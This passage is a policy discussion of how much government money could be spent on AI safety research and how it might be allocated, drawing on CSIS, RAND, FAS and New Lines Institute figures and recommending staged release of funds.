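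Ten billion dollars is about 18 times all the outside grants for AI safety in 2025, but it is a modest sum for a government. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts US government spending on all non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Even spread over ten years, the $10 billion would provide $1 billion a year, which would have nearly tripled the AI safety field's funding in 2025.

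Governments have more reason than private investors to fund research whose benefits no one can keep private. ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, argues that philanthropy is too limited to correct this market failure. It cites the NIH as a success, where public money led to more patents without driving out private investment.

Getting the money may be the hardest part. According to CSIS, a national commission recommended in 2021 that non-defence spending on AI research reach $16 billion by 2025, but the actual figure was about a fifth of that. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a later RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), presents managing AI's risks as part of competing with other countries. That argument may persuade politicians who care little about safety for its own sake.

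Even with a larger budget, officials would have to choose between funding people and funding approaches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* found that about 6% of the National Science Foundation's AI funding went to making systems robust and about 2% to making them interpretable, so a bigger AI budget alone might add little for safety. New Lines Institute (2026) proposes spending $1.5 billion over five years on "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine machine learning with explicit logical rules. This approach is admirably concrete, but if it proved wrong, the government would have spent nearly three times the whole AI safety field's 2025 grants on it. The government should therefore release the money in stages.
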